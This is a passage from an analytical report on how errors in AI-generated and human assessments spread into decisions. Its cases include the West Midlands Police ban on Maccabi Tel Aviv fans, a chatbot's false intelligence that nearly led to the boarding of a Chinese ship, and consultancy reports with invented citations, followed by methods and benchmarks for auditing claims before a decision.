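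| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver; fans also damaged other vehicles |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The statement about the river turned a victim into several attackers. In the repeated-translation experiment, the vehicle at fault in a road accident similarly became the victim, but that took dozens of handoffs, compared with only a few at West Midlands Police. According to Cooke, the force had already assessed the Dutch reports that contained the correct version.

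The number 5,000 has two competing explanations. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but were referring to Paris, where the Israeli national team had played. If so, the figure was passed on correctly but attached to the wrong city. Guildford told MPs that the silver commander had estimated how many officers the Dutch would have needed over three or four days. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 6 January, he agreed that nobody had checked this with Amsterdam. The arithmetic roughly fits his explanation, since 1,200 officers a day for four days makes 4,800. Even if he is right, the report presented an estimate as the size of an actual deployment.

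Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had visited Amsterdam and studied the Dutch reports, and he suggested how the force might have arrived at 500 to 600 fans. In UK Parliament's transcript of the December hearing, he described 50 to 70 fans involved in trouble over a flag and taxis, and about 400 Israelis in a casino whom another group was waiting to ambush. He thought someone had added the two numbers together, which would mean the police had counted several hundred potential victims as attackers. The total is about 470 at most, however, so his explanation does not account for the whole figure.

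Guildford defended his officers by suggesting that the Dutch police had changed their account under local pressure. An assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, told MPs that two Dutch officers had told him about pressure from city hall. Such pressure might explain what the Dutch said in late 2025, but it is a poor explanation for the mayor of Amsterdam's letter of November 2024 or the Dutch inspectorate's report of spring 2025. Both gave the same broad account before anyone in Birmingham had planned the match. The Home Affairs Committee summarised that account as some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people.

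The corrected version still includes fans pulling down a flag, attacking taxis and singing racist chants. Lord Mann agreed that their chants could provoke a reaction in Birmingham. The force had a true account that justified careful planning, but it gave the advisory group a more alarming one.

### Machine errors and human errors

The inspectorate attributed only one error, the West Ham match, to Copilot. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The figure of 5,000 came from a person who guessed or misheard, whether one accepts the police account or the Dutch one. The origin of the other six errors is uncertain.

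The Home Affairs Committee went further than the inspectorate, having seen confidential evidence indicating that some of the force's key claims about the Amsterdam disorder also began with a Copilot query. It found that the letter of 10 October contained information from an AI search, and described the false claims about fans in the report of 24 October as partly AI-generated. It did not publish the evidence or identify the claims. Based on public information, Copilot could be the source of anywhere from one to seven of the eight errors.

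The lesson from the case depends on how much Copilot contributed. If it invented only the match, a ban on AI searches would have removed one sentence and left the misleading picture of Amsterdam intact. If it also supplied the claims about assaults and people in the river, it gave the police much of their case. But the force could have checked those claims against its call with the Dutch and the official reports, so people would still share responsibility for the errors that reached the group.

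One false claim, that local Jewish representatives favoured the ban, seems to have arisen without any machine. Before the ban, the force consulted the Community Security Trust (CST), a charity that protects Jewish communities in Britain. A CST representative warned the police that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jews. According to the force's own record, he also predicted that a ban "would not go down well". On 7 October officers told the advisory group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match, and the report of 24 October again listed Jewish communities among the groups with concerns. On 1 December O'Hara told MPs that local Jewish representatives had been consulted and had favoured the ban.

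The warning about whom the man represented disappeared first, and by the end his view was reported as its opposite. O'Hara apologised and said he had misspoken while answering a multi-part question, and the committee found no evidence that he meant to mislead. The claim changed as much as any of the statements about Amsterdam, although everyone in the chain was a person who could have telephoned the original source.

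One of the MPs may also have misread the minutes. Kohler quoted the minutes of 7 October as showing that the police preferred a ban "in the absence of intelligence". Guildford replied by quoting the fourth page, where the silver commander used the phrase about Aston Villa's own fans, who did not concern him. If Kohler had that passage in mind, he quoted the words accurately but applied them to the wrong supporters.

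### Confirmation bias and the bypassed intelligence unit

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both what the police told the advisory group and how strongly they said it. The inspectorate defines confirmation bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*).

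The errors fit that finding, since all seven statements about Amsterdam made the disorder look larger or the Maccabi fans more dangerous. Seven independent errors, each equally likely to go either way, would all lean in this direction about once in 128 cases. These errors were not independent, because four of them describe the same supposed group of 500 to 600 fans. A single slanted answer from Copilot could also have produced several of them. Even then, someone who doubted the case for a ban would have been more likely to notice that the official Dutch reports contradicted Copilot's answer.

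The force's choice of whom to consult supports the same conclusion. It spoke to police in the Netherlands, where there had been violence, but not to forces in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully, according to the Commons statement in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*. The national football policing unit also tried twice to reach the Israeli police through the Foreign Office, but failed both times.

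However, that statement to the Commons went beyond what Cooke had written by explaining confirmation bias to mean that the force had sought only evidence for a ban it already wanted. Cooke found that the early plans showed a genuine desire to accommodate the fans, and that the bias played a part in how the force came to prefer a ban. Planning to host supporters and then giving too much weight to one alarming call is a different mistake from setting out to exclude them.

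The error about the West Ham match looks more like the automation bias found in experiments on people who rely on machine output than like confirmation bias. Several officers accepted a plausible claim that nobody had a particular reason to question. The sentence about the match, as inspectors quote it, contained no allegation of trouble, so it supported no conclusion.

The force had a unit that should have caught both kinds of error. O'Hara told MPs that because the match was unusual, the force had appointed an intelligence bronze commander to gather information from every source and help assess the threat. Cooke found that this officer took no part in preparing the report of 24 October, and that some of its contents had never passed through the intelligence structure. The force therefore did not properly validate everything it relied on, although the chair had asked for information "capable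 of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

An outside review did not catch the errors either. At the force's request, the UK Football Policing Unit reviewed the decision on 20 October, and Guildford later told MPs that the unit had supported it. The unit's head, Chief Constable Mark Roberts, said his review acknowledged conflicting accounts of Amsterdam and hostile acts on both sides. But he first read the detail of the Dutch call during that review, in material from West Midlands Police. The review could therefore test whether the decision followed from the force's information, but it was not a second source for that information.

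Roberts also had a report by Lord Mann on the Amsterdam violence but did not pass it to the force. He told MPs that the police's direct conversation with the Dutch had superseded it. He thought nothing in the report would have changed the decision, and he may be right. Still, an unrecorded call took precedence over a written report that others could have checked.

### Whether the errors caused the ban

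The invented match almost certainly did not cause the ban. The commanders heard about the match on 17 September and kept planning to admit the fans. The advisory group made its decision on 16 October, before it received the report that mentioned the match. O'Hara used the same sequence of events to argue that nobody had searched for the match to justify a ban, and the dates support him on this narrow point.

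By the police's own account, however, the claims about how Maccabi's fans had behaved in Amsterdam were decisive. Roberts said the Dutch call was the "tipping point", and Guildford agreed. O'Hara accepted that the police could have managed the threat from local people by bringing the fans in on coaches and keeping them apart, but he said the added fear that the fans would go after residents changed the assessment.

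It is harder to show that the false details were decisive. Cooke found that the oral briefings of 7 and 16 October were largely free of them. But the letter of 10 October reached the chair six days before the decision, and Cooke thought its errors must have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they recommended a ban. The Home Affairs Committee found that part of that letter came from an AI search. The group decided before it saw the report, so the West Ham match could not have influenced its decision, but other material that Copilot produced may have.

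The errors could affect the decision again at the meeting on 24 October, when the group was supposed to consider the ban afresh using a briefing that contained eight errors. The group kept the ban. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), says this briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That can be true only of the decision to keep the ban, because the original decision was made eight days earlier.

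An accurate report might also have led to a ban. In early September the force had received high-confidence intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. Police also remembered the 2023 visit of Legia Warsaw's supporters, which ended in serious disorder and about 50 arrests. In *Viewpoint*, an opinion article for police readers, Hobbs (2026) argues that the ban was harsh but justifiable despite the errors, and cites precedents at other matches. The group had also just defended its decision against the Prime Minister, which may have made it reluctant to reverse it.

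There is also reason to think accurate information could have changed the outcome. Excluding all away fans was, in Cooke's words, "a wholly exceptional decision", and milder measures were available. When Glasgow Rangers played in Manchester after an earlier riot there, their fans gathered in Wigan, received their tickets on the coaches and travelled under escort to the ground. Lord Mann had proposed a similar arrangement from London. Such a plan would have looked more practical if the group had known that the Amsterdam disorder involved dozens of Maccabi fans rather than hundreds, and that many Israelis were victims. Cooke found that the force's emphasis left members "little or no option" but to accept a ban.

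Two councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group, and the committee could not rule out political influence on the group's decision. Cooke found no sign that political interference had swayed individual officers, but he left the force's contacts with local politicians for a later report.

The exaggerated account of Amsterdam probably contributed to the ban, but nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without it. Copilot's share is smaller and even less certain, because the public does not know which parts of that account came from Copilot. As in the Curveball case, inquiries could establish that a claim was false and who had passed it on far more easily than what would have happened without it.

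### What the police told Parliament

After the match, in a letter to the committee dated 21 November, O'Hara repeated the figures of 500 to 600 fans and 5,000 officers. The earlier report had described the fans as "apparently intentionally" targeting Muslim communities. In the letter, as quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Amsterdam mayor says she does not recognise Birmingham police claim*, O'Hara wrote that they had "deliberately targeted" those communities. The letter dropped "apparently" and introduced the claim with "Intelligence indicated that", which may have made it sound better supported.

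The Sunday Times published the Dutch police's objections a day or two later. Guildford then went back to Wilkinson, the chief inspector who had been on the call, and told MPs on 1 December that he believed him. Asking Wilkinson was a reasonable way to find out what he remembered, but it could not show what had happened in Amsterdam, as Kohler pointed out when he asked what else Guildford had done. Guildford said that he had also spoken to the silver and gold commanders, but their knowledge of the call came from Wilkinson too, so they were not independent sources.

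The police also misstated the source of the West Ham match. On 1 December Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping", and when Kohler suggested it came from an AI search, he replied "not at all". On 6 January he said that officers had found the match through Google and told the committee, "We do not use AI." O'Hara said the same about this search.

Guildford learned of the Copilot search on 9 January and corrected the record three days later. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for 'erroneous' Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* (2026) quotes his explanation that his belief was "honestly held" and rested on what others had told him. In his letter of 15 January, he added that a football officer had also done a Google search. His account to MPs on 6 January was therefore partly true, but it left out the Copilot search.

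The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him or O'Hara about it. By 6 January, however, people inside the force knew Copilot had been used. The committee criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier.

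The false denial followed the same path as the false match. Somebody produced an account of the search, others passed it up, and the person at the top confidently presented it to people who could not check it. Both times, the fault was that the record of where the information came from had been lost. If the silver commander's plan had recorded "Copilot search, 5 September, not checked" beside the match, an officer might have removed the match, and Guildford could have answered the committee correctly.

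Guildford has since retired. The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeats the finding that the match came from Copilot, notes that the force gave inspectors contradictory evidence about this, and recommends human checks on AI-assisted intelligence. The magazine presents the Copilot evidence as new, although Cooke's January letter already contained the interviewee's account.

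The IOPC announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three serving officers and one member of staff. It is examining possible gross misconduct by three of the five. One of the three is the member of staff, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has made no findings, and the notices the five have received do not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

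## Press reports and withdrawn documents

The inquiries into the Birmingham match could demand emails and question officers, but most errors in machine-generated assessments never get an inquiry. The public learns of them from journalists or from outsiders who notice something false in a published document. CNN revealed an alarming case on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report.

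### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as an intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

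The error therefore arose in the chatbot's first answer, but the public accounts do not show what kind of error it was. The chatbot may have fabricated the claim, with nothing in the intelligence pointing to nuclear parts, or it may have drawn a false conclusion from two genuine items, such as a vague entry in the manifest and an intercept about another cargo. The second kind of error would be harder to catch, because a reviewer who looked up each item would find that it existed. Secrecy also makes checking harder, since fewer people are allowed to read the intercepts.

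Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the standard format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The format added no evidence about the cargo, but recipients of such a report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Officials seem to have discovered the chatbot's part only when they investigated, so the report probably had no clear notice like the one the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency designed for its machine-made products. How much the format mattered is uncertain, because a wartime report of nuclear components would alarm commanders in any format.

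All four of CNN's sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. The analyst belonged to a Pacific command and the ship was in the Middle East, so the people planning the boarding may never have met the analyst or asked how the conclusion came about.

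### The check before the boarding

Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. Going back to the sources worked here, as it did in the experiments on repeated handoffs, but nobody seems to have checked them while the report was circulating or while planners prepared the boarding. The claim about the cargo was clearly decisive, and checking it before the aircraft took off would have taken no more work.

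None of the accounts explains why the officials reviewed the intelligence when they did. If the military always does this before a boarding, a safeguard worked, though late. But if they reviewed it only because one officer happened to feel uneasy, the ship escaped a boarding by luck, and the next false report would be much more dangerous than if the review were routine.

The public also does not know which chatbot the analyst used or who, if anyone, reviewed the report before it circulated. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", but officials may have established only that the intelligence did not support it. That would be reason enough to stop, but it would not prove that the ship carried no such parts.

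The same source said the report "almost started a war". CNN wrote more cautiously that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked an armed conflict. Whether a boarding would have led to war depended on China's response, which public evidence can't tell us. The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but that the error only wasted resources because officials caught it in time. This describes the outcome fairly but understates the risk the military took.

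### One story in many outlets

Everything the public knows about the case comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Readers cannot tell whether all four saw the report or some heard about it from the others. Other outlets repeated the story within days, so counting their articles as separate confirmation would be circular reporting.

Some retellings also changed the facts after a single handoff. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* and Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) each differ from another account of the same CNN article:

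| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the error? | Officials who examined the analyst's report (CNN, as quoted by Slashdot) | A special operations command analyst (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Who said aircraft were in the air? | One of the two sources who described the boarding preparations, and one other (CNN, as quoted by Slashdot) | The two other sources (The Jerusalem Post) |
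| How did the military respond to CNN? | It did not respond (Schuler) | It declined to comment (Raw Story) |

The Jerusalem Post's version credits an analyst at the command that produced the false report with catching it. It also makes the evidence look broader, because all four sources appear to confirm the military preparations, when CNN had three. These are small slips in ordinary news writing, but an inquiry that relied on the article would misidentify who found the error.

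Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for an investigation on 21 September, the date of a news release listed by Targeted News Service. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the facts. In the passages quoted by IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators relied on public reports and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination". The letter contains no evidence beyond the press reports, so it does not independently confirm them, even though Warner has access to secrets as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

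Five weeks later, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, were less guarded. They wrote to President Trump that the near-miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China" (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November and for information about any earlier incidents involving chatbots. No inspector general appears to have published findings on the ship, and the Pentagon does not seem to have given its own public account.

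### Decisions that went ahead

Both letters also raise a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in late February. Raskin and Garcia say it killed 123 children. The senators cite press reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that investigators found two central failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and military computer systems did not share information with each other.

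These explanations can both be true, since old data can remain in one system after someone has corrected it in another. Neither requires a language model to have written anything false, but Raskin and Garcia raised the possibility that the military had acted on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". The evidence made public so far clearly shows an omission in the decision chain that led to the strike, but it doesn't establish how much the machine contributed.

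Raskin and Garcia's letter also cites reports that Trump spent hours using the chatbot Grok at an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if their president, Nicolás Maduro, were captured. US forces captured Maduro the following month. Nothing public shows that the answer was wrong or that Trump relied on it. If he did, the chain had only one handoff, from the chatbot to Trump, with no analyst or briefer who might have questioned the answer.

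### KPMG and Deloitte

Companies' errors usually become public because the document is public. In 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew "Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI", a report on how businesses use AI. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) says the report's case studies contained numerous AI-generated errors and false claims, and credits GPTZero with finding them and the Financial Times with reporting them. GPTZero sells software that detects machine-written text, so it benefits from such discoveries, but the withdrawal suggests that KPMG could not defend the report.

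Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed the use of a language model.

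In both cases, false statements got through review at a firm that sells its care and expertise. Neither case shows that the false statements led anyone to make a bad decision. The Australian department said that the substance and recommendations of Deloitte's report had not changed. But if the recommendations did not depend on the false references, those references gave the client no reason to accept the recommendations and only made the report look better researched.

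A company deciding whether to buy AI tools might mistake KPMG's false case studies for other firms' experience, and a later report might repeat them without a link to the original. Withdrawing the document does not remove its claims from other people's memos.

### Cancelled contracts for veterans' services

No well-documented case has emerged of a lender, insurer, compliance or due-diligence team making a bad decision because of a false statement in a machine-written assessment. Such cases may well exist, but these firms seldom publish their files.

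The nearest case comes from government purchasing. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI tool on Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. According to ProPublica, the tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if it classified them as dispensable. ProPublica found that the tool used only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only tens of thousands of dollars. Its reporting led two senators to ask for an investigation.

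A contract's opening pages may not explain what the work is for, so the tool could miss the most important facts before it assigned a label. It omitted information by design and then fabricated values. An official who saw only the label and the value could not have noticed either problem.

GovExec (2025) reported that lawmakers had counted more than 650 cancelled contracts by the end of May, and that their preliminary review found most appeared to provide services directly to veterans or to support critical operations. The total was not limited to cancellations that resulted from the tool's labels. The department said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and its secretary, Doug Collins, maintained that the cuts would not affect mission-critical programmes. Officials therefore acted after a faulty assessment, and some of the contracts they cancelled were ones the tool had marked. It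 is unknown how many of the cancelled contracts would have survived without the tool.

### False alerts and invented towns

The publicly reported errors in emergency information have been odd but not deadly. In January 2026 the US National Weather Service took down a wind forecast for part of Idaho after the Washington Post asked about its map, which showed two towns that do not exist, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that staff had used generative AI to make the map. Residents could easily see that the names were absurd. A real town in the wrong place would have been harder to notice and could have mattered more in a storm.

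Summaries of police radio can contain more plausible errors. In December 2025 the BBC reported that CrimeRadar, an app that turns police radio traffic into public alerts, had sent false reports of crimes in the United States. In one case it apparently mistook talk of "Shop with a Cop", a charity event, for a report that someone had shot an officer. The company apologised for the distress. Because police officers are sometimes shot, a duty officer could not dismiss such an alert as easily as a town called Whata Bod.

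An older case involved no language model. In June 2017 the Los Angeles Times's Quakebot, a program that fills in a standard story from official earthquake alerts, reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. The earthquake was real but had happened in 1925. Seismologists had been correcting its location in a database, and the correction set off a false alert, which Quakebot reproduced accurately. People in Santa Barbara could tell that there had been no new earthquake.

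No published report links any of these three errors to an evacuation or another emergency decision. But all three reached the public, where thousands of people could compare them with what they knew, whereas a false line in an operations centre's summary has perhaps a dozen readers, most of them busy.

### What known cases leave out

A case becomes known only if someone notices the error and someone makes it public. Suppose people notice 90 percent of serious errors, and one in five of those becomes public. There would then be about six serious errors for each known case. If people notice only 30 percent, and one in a hundred of those becomes public, there would be about 330. The case of the Chinese ship is consistent with either figure. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but gives no number.

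Known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a reference does not exist, which is how Deloitte's problem came to light, but a critic needs the original files to show that a summary left out the one important warning. Omissions are therefore probably far more common than press coverage suggests. Dramatic consequences also attract attention. People had a reason to talk to CNN because aircraft were in the air, while a false report that led a commander to do nothing would probably not have become public.

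Reports can also overstate AI's role. A failure involving AI makes a better headline than one involving a missed note, so journalists and politicians may blame a machine for mistakes that people made. Officials may also find it convenient to blame a chatbot. The West Midlands Police case is unusual because investigators had the power to distinguish machine errors from human ones, though even they could not do so completely in public.

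Case reports are still good evidence that an error can pass through a particular chain of decisions. The ship case, if CNN's sources are right, shows that a chatbot's false answer can reach an armed boarding party. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of machine-assisted intelligence reports or the share that proved false.

The senators asked inspectors general to find out whether other significant failures had occurred without becoming public. But if investigators look only for incidents that someone inside the military has already recognised as failures, they will miss errors that nobody noticed. To find those, they would also have to check a random sample of reports, including ones that led to no action.

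## Methods for auditing an assessment before a decision

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they read the intelligence behind the report. An audit does this deliberately and earlier, before any aircraft take off. The audit below has six steps, which a duty officer can work through with the assessment on one screen and the sources on another. No study in this section tested all six steps together, although several tested one or two.

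### A flood report with four errors

In an invented case, a river is rising beside a care home. At 06:00 an emergency manager has to decide whether to move the residents by bus now or wait until 09:00, when ambulances will be free. A language model has condensed the night's log into four sentences:

> The river stands at 4.2 metres, and the levee beside the care home is leaking. According to two reports, water covers East Road. Staff have moved the care home's 38 residents upstairs. The school on Hill Street is open as a shelter.

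Waiting looks sensible, because the residents are upstairs and the buses would have to use East Road.

The manager first marks the decisive claims, which are those that would change the decision if they were false. The number of residents isn't decisive, because it affects how many buses to send but not whether to send them. The claim about the school isn't decisive either, because there is another shelter nearby. The other four claims are decisive.

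The second step is to split the text into single statements, which turns four sentences into six claims. This matters most for the third sentence, because a checker who finds the 38 residents in the log may tick the whole sentence without checking the part about moving upstairs.

Third, the manager traces each claim to the original log entry, not an earlier summary. Fourth, they check that the entry supports the claim and that the claim keeps every "may" and "unconfirmed" in the entry. Fifth, they trace each report to the person or instrument that observed the event and count the independent sources. Finally, the manager puts the assessment aside and searches the log for anything else that would change the decision.

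| Claim | Decisive? | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river stands at 4.2 metres | Yes | 05:40, gauge reading of 4.2 metres | Supported |
| The levee is leaking | Yes | 05:20, a neighbour thinks it "may be seeping"; nobody has looked | Lost qualifier |
| Two reports say that water covers East Road | Yes | 05:25, a bus driver's call; 05:35, a police message passing on that call | One source counted twice |
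| The care home has 38 residents | No | The home's register | Supported |
| Staff have moved them upstairs | Yes | Nothing | Fabrication |
| The school is open as a shelter | No | 05:30, the caretaker confirms it | Supported |
| (Missing from the assessment) | Yes | 05:50, the reservoir's operator will release water at 07:00, raising the river by half a metre | Omission |

The choice now looks different because the river will rise two hours before the ambulances are free, and the residents may still be on the ground floor. A call to the care home would establish where they are, and someone there could look at the levee from a window. Only one driver has reported water on East Road, so a patrol car could check it while the buses load.

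These steps compare the assessment with the log, so they cannot detect a mistake in the log. For example, the bus driver may have meant West Road. When the decision depends on a claim, speaking to the person who reported it is better than rereading the entry.

### How automated checkers work

Software can do much of the splitting, tracing and testing, and this work is still needed even though models have improved. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on a public test of summarising in October 2026, the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent.

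*FActScore* (2023) is an early example of a claim-level check, which splits a text into single statements and compares each with the sources. A language model breaks the text into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and a second step looks for support for each fact in a chosen source. The score is:

number of supported facts ÷ number of all facts

The flood report would score 4 out of 6, or 5 out of 6 if the checker accepted "may be seeping" as support for "is leaking". The claim about East Road would pass, because the log does contain two reports. Like citation precision, the score does not count omissions such as the reservoir notice.

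*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it, none of which holds for a flood log: nobody can dispute whether a source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the sources neither conflict nor overlap.

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, is one of the most accurate recent checkers. It works in five stages:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it has received and which parts need checking.
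2. The software puts each part to models from different companies as a closed question with a fixed set of answers.
3. It stores every answer with its source, so that a reviewer can see what the verdict rests on.
4. Starting from even odds, it raises or lowers the odds that the claim holds with each answer. A cap limits how far one answer can move them.
5. It counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree. A slower and more expensive model also reads the claim, unless the first two are both confident that the source supports it.

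The fourth stage counts evidence with a shared origin only once, a rule needed to check the claim about East Road. But Hobbs and Hinson tested the checker with one supplied text per claim and switched off the part that weighs several sources, so their results do not show whether the checker can detect circular reporting.

### Accuracy against human judges

LLM-AggreFact is a public collection of 29,320 test claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50 percent. In November 2026, the checker GauntletScore reached 79.5 percent, level with the best single model on the public ranking. On average across the collection's 11 datasets, it accepted 81.9 percent of supported claims and rejected 77.2 percent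 of unsupported ones.

Suppose a page has 40 claims and two of them are unsupported. At these rates, the checker would flag one or two of the unsupported claims and about seven of the 38 sound ones. Staff would have to review eight or nine flagged claims to find the one or two that are unsupported. About 1.5 percent of the claims the checker passed would be unsupported, compared with 5 percent of all claims on the page. The checker is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but its pass is not enough to clear a claim the decision depends on.

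The dataset most like a situation report pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries there, while one of its component models caught 21 on its own. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that this component misjudged. It got eight of those right because it read one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail. AI agents did this analysis and no person checked it, but it is some evidence that splitting a text into statements is worth the effort.

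The human labels are imperfect too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16 percent of the data was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so even a perfect checker would not score 100 percent. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 88 percent. Three model judges agreed with the human labels on 80 to 95 percent of claims, depending on the judge and the person. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one person had accepted, mostly borderline cases in which it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. An auditor looking for lost qualifiers may prefer that stricter standard.

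Errors in single verdicts can also cancel out in the totals. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a human expert's review of 99 verdicts by a model, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". The expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The expert and the model often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it, but their counts of supported claims were close. An agency can therefore rely on such a checker more for estimating a tool's overall error rate than for judging a single claim, such as whether a levee is leaking.

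Some models are less accurate at checking summaries of long sources. *LongNovel* (2026) tested checkers on summaries of fiction, with source texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Claude 4.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy fell from 76 percent on the shortest texts to 67 percent on the longest, while DeepSeek-v4-flash's rose from 79 to 83 percent. Because the effect of length varies by model, a buyer should test a checker on logs as long as the ones it will be used on.

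### Numbers from the wrong place

As the lorry story in the repeated-translation experiment showed, a number can survive while the claim around it becomes false.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 211 results reported in research papers written by AI agents against the agents' own files and found that 53 lacked proper support. In 47 of these, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported 1.57 as a result, but that figure was the number of seconds a step had taken.

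A simple test that accepts any number found somewhere in the files passed 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported claims. A language model given the best-matching entries accepted 36 percent. The study's own checker, which accepted 13 percent, compares the words around a number in the paper with those around it in the files and tests whether nearby wrong values would match equally well. Of the 52 claims that both the checker and the language model accepted, 51 were traceable.

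The stricter checker also failed to certify about half of the traceable results. Among the claims it did not certify, people judged 57 percent traceable in one sample and 72 percent in another. "Not verified" is therefore a reason to have a person check the claim, because treating all such claims as false would discard more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

A cruder rule in GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

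### Missing facts

Checkers do much worse when the error is an omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, started with accurate notes of medical consultations and made faulty copies, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. They had model judges score the faulty and accurate versions against the transcript. A judge that could not tell the two apart would give the faulty one the lower score half the time by chance.

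Across eight designs, the judges ranked the versions correctly in 79 to 94 percent of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Adding an instruction to look for missing information, rewording the prompt and asking eight times did not make any design usable on single notes. The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught about 40 percent of the faulty notes but also flagged 32 percent of the complete ones.

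*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at spotting deleted text and do substantially better when a marker shows where something is missing. An auditor cannot add such markers without already knowing what the summary left out.

Unlike automatic checkers, people do not seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues found that the doctors who edited draft replies caught the two about equally often, though they missed most of both. This suggests that an office with an automatic checker should use its people mainly to look for omissions.

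A newer method, described in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), replaces one fact in the source with a false alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. Someone must choose the fact first, so the method suits a checklist better than an open-ended search.

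*OmitEHR* (2026) learns which facts matter from old summaries that doctors wrote, then lists important-looking sentences in a patient's record that a machine's summary doesn't cover. For 25 hospital stays, doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from its list, compared with 3.3 from a series of language-model steps. An emergency service has fewer old summaries, and the software would learn little from routine ones about a reservoir release during a flood.

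### Inferences and lost qualifiers

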